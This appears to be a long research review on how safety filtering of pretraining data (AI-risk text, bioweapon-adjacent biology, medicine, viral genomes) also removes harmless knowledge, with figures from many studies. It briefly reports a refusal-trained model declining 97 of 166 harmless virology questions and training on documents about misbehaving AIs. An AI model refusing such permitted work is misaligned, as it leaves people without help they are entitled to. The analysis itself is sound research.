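None of the seven tests has many questions about AI, computing or technology, the subjects in which a filter for text about AI is most likely to reduce a model's knowledge. Tice and colleagues say their filter leaves basic knowledge of AI intact, but their description of the keyword list makes this doubtful.

Some terms on the list remove any document they appear in. These include 151 general AI terms, such as "LLM", "large language models" and "transformer", and the names of nine AI laboratories and 29 safety organisations. They also include 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, which removes some science fiction. The list also removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "ai" or "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "evil", anywhere in the text.

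These rules would remove an encyclopedia article on neural networks and a news report about an OpenAI product. A page about a hospital robot that kills bacteria matches both halves of a pair. The list of negative nouns includes "goals", so a school's account of its robotics club could match. "Transformer" can also mean electrical equipment and "LLM" a law degree, and the matching ignores capitalization. Unless the full patterns exclude such cases, the filter removed some text about electrical engineering and law.

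Tice and colleagues knew that they were removing too much. They built the list to catch all 230 documents about misbehaving AI or similar beings in a hand-labelled set of 529 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and they accepted false positives to do so. They describe the removed text as mostly technical documents, articles and essays on science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters. The most common triggers include "machine learning" and "neural networks". They warn that a rule-based filter like theirs is probably unsuitable for a commercial model, but it was a reasonable choice for testing whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour.

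The paper includes three of the removed documents. One is a local news report about a public meeting on the military use of AI, and another is an essay about kinds of AI that developers should avoid. The third has almost nothing to do with AI. It is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free course on professional networking, then speculates that humans would always have been at war with another equally intelligent species. All three had passed a check by GPT-5.1, so the average removed document may well be even less relevant.

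Only a large loss of this knowledge would show up in the table. MMLU has about 110 questions on machine learning among its 14,000. If a model that used to answer half of them correctly had to guess, its MMLU score would fall by 0.2 points, and the published scores are rounded to the nearest point. If the same happened on the 300 or so questions on computer science and computer security, the total fall would be 0.7 points. The scores for these four subjects would be far more informative than the total, and anyone can compute them because Tice and colleagues have released their models.

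One indirect sign suggests that the filtered model knew less about AI. Tice and colleagues gave the models personality questionnaires in which each question told the model that it was an AI. Before post-training, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the other models' answers. The researchers suggest that it did not understand well how an AI system should behave. That may be harmless, or even welcome, in a model that only writes code. It would matter more in one that answers questions about AI in the news, advises officials on AI policy, or helps with AI research.

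### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained the first on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, the second on the same amount of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through post-training for reasoning, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

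The only general ability results the researchers report are that the three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, or on a set of Codeforces programming problems, and that all three scored as expected for their size. This suggests that advanced reasoning was not harmed. But reinforcement learning had just trained all three models on very similar tasks, so these are the abilities most likely to have recovered. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so if one model answered three quarters of them correctly, another would have to score about 8 percentage points lower for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling error. Tice and colleagues measured losses in school science, physical common sense and MMLU, for which OpenAI reports no comparable scores.

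The benefits also shrank. The aligned documents improved answers to questions like those in Tice and colleagues' tests, but in realistic conversations the aligned and misaligned documents mostly gave similar results. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones.

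Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later found similar fragility in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They midtrained models of up to 110 billion parameters to follow a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. After 190 million tokens about the charter and a round of neutral examples, the largest model followed it 90% of the time. When 2% of the examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13%. Each comparison included a control model trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text, a control that Tice and colleagues' late additions lack.

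*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports no loss of capability after training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that encourage compassion for animals. That is a tiny amount of text, so the result is weak evidence about capability losses from training on billions of tokens. The gain in compassion disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Evidence so far is mixed on whether such benefits survive post-training, which matters to a developer deciding whether to accept a few lost points on common sense.

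### Losing track of what is real

A model that reads millions of synthetic documents in the form of news reports and research papers might become worse at telling real things from invented ones, and none of these capability tests measure that ability. The documents that Tice and colleagues used describe events that never happened. One that OpenAI reprints is set in a data centre where an AI monitor named Astra checks code written by another AI named Quill.

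Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found this in models trained on synthetic documents and named it reality drift. They asked models whether various companies, people and objects were real or fictional, and recorded the probability each model gave to "real". They compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on the documents. The common shortcut is to train the post-trained model on them. The alternative, which they call grafting, is to train the pretrained model on the documents and then add the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained model. Grafting comes closer to real midtraining.

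| | Original model | Trained after post-training | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of general tests | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| Gap in belief between real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Probability that Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |

The documents described AI systems with particular hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. They were not about Harry Potter or Tyrell Corporation, the company that makes artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*. Yet the model came to rate it more likely than not that Harry Potter exists. The average score on the general tests, which cover graduate-level science, broad knowledge, instruction following and tool use, fell by 5.6 points with the shortcut and 3.1 with grafting. From that average alone, the damage would have seemed modest.

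Nutter and colleagues also found that the models' preferences became less consistent when they chose between pairs from a list of 500 items. Putting a special tag in front of every synthetic document reduced the reality drift, roughly halving belief in fictional and made-up things in the models trained on the documents after post-training. However, the tag also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach.

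The effect was probably smaller in Tice and colleagues' models, because their documents were about 1% of a very large mixture of ordinary text and full post-training came afterwards. Grafting imitates that order of training, and it caused much less drift than the shortcut, but still a substantial amount. It would be easy to ask Tice and colleagues' eleven models the same questions about real and fictional things. A good place to start would be the unfiltered model with aligned documents throughout training, which had the lowest average on the seven tests.

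## Losses in harmless fields next to the filtered one

Filtering out one field is most likely to cause unintended losses in neighboring fields. When developers remove text about biological weapons, the model may also learn less about immunology, medicine and vaccine research.

### How a filter reaches neighbouring fields

The simplest cause is shared vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues made their keyword list by having a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on topics close to biological weapons, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so up to 60% could come from general biology papers. A random sample of the final 6,178 terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" (cells that help the body respond faster to past infections if they return)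 and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA. Two terms are enough to flag a document, so an ordinary textbook chapter on vaccination could easily be flagged.

A classifier that takes context into account makes fewer of these mistakes. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which can refer to virology or computer security depending on the words around it. But most documents cover more than one topic, which is a problem for any filter that keeps or drops whole documents. In a large collection of educational web pages, Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing them discards about as much other text as medical text.

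Even the papers that define the forbidden subject contain a mix of hazardous and harmless text. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, scored the sentences in the collection of weapons-related papers that accompanies WMDP and, at their chosen threshold, marked only 40.5% of the collection as hazardous.

Specialised text also teaches general ideas. A paper about how a virus enters a cell explains what receptors are, so a model trained on fewer such papers has fewer chances to learn about receptors. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about removing knowledge from a trained model. Harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary, sentence patterns and lines of reasoning, so weakening one also weakens the other.

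Lee and colleagues measured this overlap in a 14-billion-parameter model. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered each question and reduced it from 5,120 dimensions to a two-dimensional map. The region of the map that held 90% of WMDP's biology questions also held 43% of MMLU's harmless virology questions. The reduction can make questions look closer together than they are, so the true overlap may be smaller.

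How much capability a model loses to filtering also depends on how often the remaining text covers the same ideas. Researchers can measure this loss only by training models on filtered text.

### Filtering out biology that is close to weapons

O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 410 million web documents for pretraining and a smaller collection for midtraining. For both of their main filtered models, they used only the keyword list to filter the pretraining data, which removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million. The two models differ in midtraining. For the strongly filtered model, they again used only the keyword list, which removed 9.36% of the documents. For the other model, here called the mixed one, a classifier reviewed every document that the list had flagged. It removed 4.96% of the documents, and they replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had approved.

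The classifier was a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. They set a very low threshold, removing any document with a part that scored above 1.05% for weapons-related content.

The keyword list removed far too much. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on a labelled set of scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages, where it had 98% recall and 44% precision. The set had about 10,800 documents on the target topics and 19,500 harmless ones, so the list must have flagged about 13,500 of the harmless ones, or 69%.

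That set is not typical of web text, but another of their models gives a rough idea of how the list performed on the real training data. For this model, the classifier also reviewed the flagged pretraining documents, but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, and removed only 0.94% of all documents. It rated only about one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely harmful than not. If it was right, about 30 million of the 35 million documents that the list removed were false positives, though this estimate is rough because the classifier surely missed some harmful documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data, but they write that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. Even the classifier with the low threshold removed a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

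The general tests showed very little damage. Besides MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag, O'Brien and colleagues used LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people can guess that word only after reading the whole passage. They tried all four combinations of filters. The table gives the scores as percentages, and its last column leaves out LAMBADA.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average | Average without LAMBADA |
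|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 | 59.04 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 | 58.28 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 | 59.16 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 | 59.22 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 | 58.68 |

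The strong filter lowered the average by half a point, while the mixed filter appeared to raise it by 1.8 points. Without LAMBADA, where the mixed model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one, that gain shrinks to 0.1 points. LAMBADA tests guessing the last word of a passage, which removing biology papers is unlikely to improve, and O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the rise.

LAMBADA scores seem to move easily for reasons unrelated to filtering. A little further training on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and mixed models by 9.7 and 7.6 points. A second set of scores in the same paper puts the unfiltered model at 51.87% before that training, instead of 47.08%, and the mixed model at 54.10%, almost the same as in the table. That cuts the mixed model's gain over the unfiltered model from 7 points to 2.2. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether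 the filter helped.

The MMLU column is more useful. Both models with only keyword filtering in midtraining scored about 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered model. The random seed could explain one gap of that size, but two such gaps make a small real loss more plausible. The models with a classifier in midtraining lost 0.1 and 1.0 points.

Neither MMLU nor the other tests focus on the neighbouring fields, so O'Brien and colleagues scored MMLU's harmless biology questions separately from 53 other subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these overlap with the weapons test. This is sensible, since lower scores there could simply mean that the filter works, but these are also the subjects in which a harmful side effect is most likely. A student who asks how a flu vaccine works needs some virology, and so does a doctor who wants to know why an antiviral drug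 has stopped working. The 53 subjects include college medicine, clinical knowledge and anatomy, but the average hides their individual scores.

Lower virology scores count as a success or a loss depending on where the developer draws the line between acceptable and dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to draw that line and used the existing weapons test as their target. They also warn that removing so much text may affect models "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". They have released the models, so anyone can test them separately on virology and medical genetics.

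### Filtering out medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford wanted to train a model with knowledge of biology but not medicine. Their forget domain, medicine, includes diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, immunology, virology, neurology and medical genetics. They kept non-medical genetics, biochemistry, public health, epidemiology, psychology, and pregnancy and childcare. A filter that can remove medicine without hurting biology should also be able to separate many fields that are easier to tell apart.

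The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to label individual tokens as medical or not. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to some theme. Another model described each feature, and a third sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. The researchers dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Requiring two helps keep words from biochemistry, a neighbouring field, from being labelled medical, because they often activate a general feature about health. The researchers then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one medical feature, to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

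This procedure is too slow for an entire training corpus, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much faster classifier. They used it to filter educational web pages and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data.

To test whether the filter harmed nearby fields, the researchers measured each model's loss on three kinds of text. PubMed articles represented medicine, bioRxiv papers represented biology, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers, mostly in physics, mathematics, computer science and philosophy, represented everything else. They call the biology papers a canary because, if a medical filter also harms related fields, the loss on biology should rise before the loss on philosophy does.

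They then varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. The models lost less biology with token filtering than with document filtering. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on held-out documents, against 0.89 for the token classifier on held-out tokens. But even a document classifier that makes no errors removes all the biology in any medical document it filters out.

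Very aggressive filtering made the models worse on everything. Larger models made up for some of the loss because they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. Developers of big models could therefore accept many false positives and still get a model that knows a lot of biology. But some loss remained, and Rathi and Radford tested only models of up to 521 million parameters.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but did not change scores on other sciences or non-scientific subjects, as one would expect from a filter with a small spillover. MMLU has few biology questions, so the slight drop on its own could be noise. The models' prediction loss on biology papers is better evidence because it averages over many more tokens.

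Even that measurement probably understates the loss for researchers whose work mixes biology and medicine, such as those studying how a gene affects heart disease in mice. Before testing, Rathi and Radford used a language model to remove medical documents from the biology papers, and then to remove unrelated tokens from the remaining documents. They had to do this to keep medicine out of the biology score, but it left little of that mixed work in the test.

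In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as their example. They filtered the corpus and periodically adjusted the model during pretraining to worsen its predictions on medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression came with higher loss on the text the model was supposed to keep learning from. This trade-off became more favourable as models grew, which fits Rathi and Radford's finding about larger models.

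### Genome and protein models without viruses

Developers of biological models have made broader cuts than this. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, leaves out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi.

The exclusion covers far more than potential weapons, including the viruses that cause measles and the common cold, viruses that ruin crops or kill livestock, and the harmless viruses that doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Scientists who design vaccines, track new variants or build safer delivery viruses may get less help from the model. Nobody knows how much less, because no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data exists for comparison.

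Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter models, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44. At every size, the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. They also compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. In the largest models, filtering lowered the average rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and left it almost unchanged on other proteins. They report that another protein model, ESM3-open, showed the same pattern after its developers excluded many viral proteins.

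This is good evidence that a filter can preserve performance outside the excluded group. It is less clear whether performance held up on close relatives of viral proteins, because the loss on other proteins was measured on a general sample of 3,000, which probably contained few such relatives. Proteins may also be easier to separate than fields of written knowledge, where papers on harmless and harmful subjects use the same words and explain the same ideas.

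The filter also excluded human viruses that Maiwald and colleagues did not class as pathogens of concern. Most of the rise in loss was on proteins from these viruses, chiefly retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the mutation task, the rank correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.34, while some other families showed almost no change. The researchers note that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had further to fall. This is a serious loss of capability for anyone working on HIV treatments or on gene therapies that use modified retroviruses, although the general score on non-viral proteins shows no problem.

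### How much does a filter have to remove?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X in 2026 that the company had looked into filtering pretraining data for chemical and biological weapons and "didn't think it was the right fit". Wei said that removing only very specific information had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. A stronger effect would probably have required "removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry knowledge from pretraining", which would have made the models much less useful for science. Wei was not convinced that the reduction in risk was worth that loss, and also expected models to rely less and less on knowledge from training because they can look things up with tools.

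Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, replied in a personal capacity. O'Brien welcomed the account but asked for evidence, including how much harmless neighbouring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or several stages, whether the tests were like textbook questions or were longer tasks written by experts, and whether the company had run the experiments at this scale or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another question was what had replaced the removed text. This had mattered in the team's own project, where replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had undone most of the loss in harmless knowledge.

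The published numbers partly support both of them. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues presented that as a success, but two thirds of the lead remained, so "relatively small effects" is also a fair description. O'Brien and colleagues reduced their model to chance on the version of the test without answer options, using a filter that dropped one document in twelve, most of them probably harmless. That is closer to the broad removal Wei describes than to a narrow one, yet the model's general scores barely moved.

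The published scores fit O'Brien's point about replacement but do not prove it. The mixed model, which had replacement text in midtraining, scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU than the strongly filtered one. But the mixed model also had a more careful filter, because the classifier let many harmless documents through. It is unclear which change helped, and the difference is small enough to be noise. A clean test would use the same filter for two models and replace the removed text with general biology in one and ordinary web pages in the other.

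The choice of replacement text also limits what knowledge the model can regain. For the mixed model, the replacement documents were those the classifier had scored at about 1% or less, the furthest from the dangerous topics. They can teach a model cell biology or genetics, but they are much less likely to teach it virology, and they can't restore facts that appeared only in the removed papers. The harmless biology test contains only high-school and college questions, so it can show whether the model has kept its textbook knowledge but not whether it would still be useful to a vaccine researcher.

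O'Brien seems to accept some loss at that level. In the same reply, O'Brien suggests that a developer could make two models from one filtered model. Most people would use a general model with limited knowledge of the sensitive field, perhaps up to the first year of a PhD. Biologists and others who had registered in advance would use a second model, trained further on the removed text. The general model would still be weaker in neighbouring fields, but the specialists most affected would avoid that loss if they could get access to the second model.

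Wei's point about tools applies to harmless knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well, so they could still read and use biology they had never learned. A scientist who can give the model the right paper will lose less than one who has to rely on its memory. But that scientist has to know which paper to look for, and a model that has never read about a field is less likely to suggest one.

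### Knowledge that may not come apart

Training two separate models would be very expensive for a large developer. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. The removable sets of neurons described earlier would avoid the expense of training twice. In the experiment, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language each had their own set, so a single training run gave 16 possible combinations.

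*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the paper on this method, also includes ordinary filtered models for comparison. Their average compute ratio on general text was 0.99 over five runs, so filtering barely affected their performance there. However, the ratio is calculated from loss, and Anthropic notes that none of the experiments tested practical tasks. The four subjects are also far apart, and removing virology while keeping nuclear physics is much easier than removing it while keeping immunology. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

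Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that virology is one of the difficult cases. They worked with models that had already finished training, starting with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B. When they trained it simply to refuse hazardous questions, its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, but its average score on harmless questions about biology, virology and subjects outside science also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. It refused 97 of 166 harmless virology questions.

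The study also tested an existing technique called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic. RMU looked much better on the harmless average, which fell only to 72.7%. But on virology questions where the model had to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list, its accuracy fell from 34.3% to 24.7%. Most of that loss would not have shown up in the wider average.

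These results show how easily a method aimed at weapons knowledge also weakens a model's performance in virology. They come from editing a finished model, so they don't predict what filtering its training text would do.

Lee and colleagues kept the hazardous text but put a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence during a further round of pretraining. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so users get refusals. This works only if the company keeps the model's parameters private, so it is unsuitable for open-weight models. The marked model scored 17.9% on WMDP's biology questions and 74.2% on the harmless average. On the virology questions without answer options, it got 29.5% right, more than with RMU, but refused 30.1%, while the original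 model refused none.

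## Losses of rare facts

A model can also lose facts unrelated to the filtered subject, because a false positive removes every fact in the document. Well-known facts survive because thousands of other documents repeat them, but a fact that only a few documents mention may be lost.

### How often a model has to read a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since in a sample of 300 such documents that they read, a third contained the answer and another 27% had some relevant information. Even so, accuracy clearly rose with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters,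 answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents were counted as relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were.

People who answered the Natural Questions with the source text in front of them did best on the ones about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then training another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because even the first model seldom answered them correctly.

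*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the chance that OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, recalled it. For English, the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 documents. It classified 82% of the English facts correctly, but it is only a rough guide, because the model recalled about 80% of them, so predicting that it recalled every fact would have been almost as accurate.

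The gap between rare and common facts is wider in small models. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of up to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia. For facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, the models were right 26% to 33% of the time, compared with 79% to 89% for more frequent facts. Larger models did better on the rare facts but no better on the frequent ones.

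Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked the references automatically. The quality of the references fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Across 16 models, size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation. At the bottom of the curve, models made up references that followed a template. At the top, quality levelled off.

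Large models have many more rare facts to lose than the small ones on which researchers test filters. The 4.8-billion-parameter model hardly knew rare facts in the first place, but this is much less true of the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models had stored facts from Wikipedia by showing them the text just before each fact and asking them to complete it. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, failed on 85% of the facts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages, though it could recall only 63.3% of those when asked an ordinary question without reasoning first.

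Reasoning would probably not recover the lost facts. In models built to reason before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those it had not stored.

Whether a model retains a fact also depends on when the fact appears in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data between 0 and 256 times. Even a single insertion raised accuracy on questions from PopQA. But a 1-billion-parameter model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training did not remember them at the end, while one given them only in the last quarter remembered more than one given them throughout. *LMEnt* (2025) similarly reports that models learn and forget facts all through pretraining, and that the share of facts newly learned was highest at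 the end. Removing a document from midtraining may therefore make a model lose more facts than removing the same document early in pretraining.

### What a biology filter removed

The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* includes a random sample of the documents removed from the midtraining text by the more careful of O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters. In this filter, a classifier checked the documents that a keyword list had flagged.

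One of the documents is a news report about oil prices from late 2021. It gives the price of Brent crude ($69.88 a barrel), describes a decision by oil-producing countries to raise output, and mentions the Omicron variant of the coronavirus because traders feared that lockdowns would reduce demand. Another is the Wikipedia page on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament in Frisco, Texas, which the organisers cancelled after the first day because of the pandemic. A third is a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of them about drought-monitoring centres in Latin America, Asia and Africa. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier, which they had trained only on English.

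The filter also removed posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In one, a programmer asks how to protect software written for Microsoft's .NET from reverse engineering, and the reply lists about ten tools. The printed text contains no obvious biology, although the post must have matched at least two terms on the keyword list to reach the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues think most of the removed StackExchange posts were false positives. The samples don't show how common such mistakes were overall, because the appendix prints two documents per source, and most of the removed documents came from a collection of scientific papers and from general web text.

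Non-technical writing about COVID-19 was a common source of false positives in both the web pages and Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label documents. They told it to flag borderline text and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID, which may have made the problem worse.

From 2020 to 2022, a report on almost any football league, airline, school or election was likely to mention the pandemic. A filter triggered by such mentions removes much of what the corpus contains about those years, including material on unrelated subjects. Such a filter can also remove much of the coverage of a place. Much of the English-language news about Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 concerned Ebola, and an article about a road or a by-election there might mention the outbreak in passing.

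The keyword list does much more harm to rare facts than random removal would, because documents about the same event tend to use the same words and so tend to be removed together. Nearly every page about the cancelled tournament, for example, explains why it was cancelled. If 8.42% of the pretraining documents had been removed at random, a fact found in 20 documents would have lost one or two of them, and the chance of losing 12 or more would have been less than one in 100 million.

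Replacement text is unlikely to fill such gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections, including C4 and Wikipedia, and found that they mostly covered the same facts. The rank correlations between the collections' counts of documents about each fact ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A developer who replaces the removed documents with text from another collection therefore mostly adds text about facts that were already common.

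### Two facts that lose the same share

Suppose that 20 documents mention one fact, and that a filter removes 12 of them because they share a keyword. Another fact appears in 20,000 documents and loses the same share, 12,000. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points between 10 and 10,000 documents. If the rise was even, that is 10 points for each tenfold increase, so losing 60% of the documents changes accuracy by

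10 × log₁₀(0.4) = −4 points

wherever on the line the fact started. The table extends the line slightly at both ends.

| Documents before | Documents after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 28% | 24% |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 58% | 54% |

Accuracy falls by 4 points on both rare and common facts, which is a seventh of the model's original accuracy on the rare facts but only a fourteenth on the common ones. TriviaQA would mostly measure the loss on common facts, because its questions are largely about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. But that loss is less likely, because the 20,000 documents about a well-known fact are usually too varied for one keyword to remove more than half of them.

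Losses of rare facts are even harder to detect in a stronger model with a test like TriviaQA. Recall levels off at the top of Smith and colleagues' curve, so a model that can already recall nearly every fact found in 8,000 documents would lose almost none of the common facts. It could still lose some of the rare ones, which few TriviaQA questions cover.

### Tests that might show the loss

No study appears to have directly measured how many rare facts a model loses to a safety filter. O'Brien and colleagues did not include a test of rare facts in their general tests. The nearest evidence is a drop in TriviaQA scores in Sam and colleagues' experiment on timing, but they had no model trained on unfiltered data, and TriviaQA mostly asks about fairly common facts. Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with training that worsens a model's predictions on medical text. They did not vary the quality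 of their classifier, and they leave the sensitivity to false positives unresolved. Mistakenly flagging a harmless document can do damage twice in their method, because the developer may remove the document and also train the model against it.

Tice and colleagues tested factual recall with PopQA, but the five models in their main comparison all scored 10% or 11%. If filtering had removed a tenth of the facts that the unfiltered model could recall, the filtered model would have scored about one point lower, a difference no larger than the rounding in the published figures.

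Newer tests target obscure facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 after removing wrong answers and near-duplicates. One question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, and the two weakest models answered 10.2%.

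For finding a filter's damage, SimpleQA Verified has several weaknesses:

- **Difficulty.** When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. A 7-billion-parameter research model would probably score too low to show a loss, as it did on PopQA.
- **Caution.** Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of the questions correctly, but it attempted only 35.5% of them and got 54.1% of those right. If a filtered model scores lower than an unfiltered one, it may have lost facts or may just decline to answer more often.
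- **Variety.** The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues thinned these out, which makes the test fairer as a general measure. But a filter tends to hit many facts about one place or period together, and a varied test has only a few questions on each.
- **Missing sources.** They also dropped 30% of the questions remaining at one stage because the publishers of the source pages had restricted the use of their sites for AI training. Some of these facts may have appeared on very few websites, so they are the kind that a filter could erase completely.

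A test of 1,000 questions is also too small to show a narrow loss. If a model gets half of them right, its score has to change by more than about 4 points to stand out from sampling error, so a filter could make the model miss 30 more questions without a detectable drop.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a similar test of facts that users care about. Each answer is a name, number or term, so a model can't get it right by guessing yes or no. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the model probably saw the fact in training, but the test leaves out facts that appear only in sources such as local newspapers.

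Calderon and colleagues' test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts with ten questions each and would give the most detailed picture. It separates facts that a model never stored from those it stored but can't recall, which would show whether a filter had removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach. Their results also show why multiple-choice tests can hide a loss. A model may know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when asked which band played its first gig there. When the answer was among the options, such reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Profiling a frontier model on all the questions costs about $500, very little compared with the cost of training one.

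### Looking facts up instead

Losing rare facts matters less if a model can look them up. With tools such as search, models score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts that the researchers put in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a company that keeps its model's parameters private could give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered knowledge.

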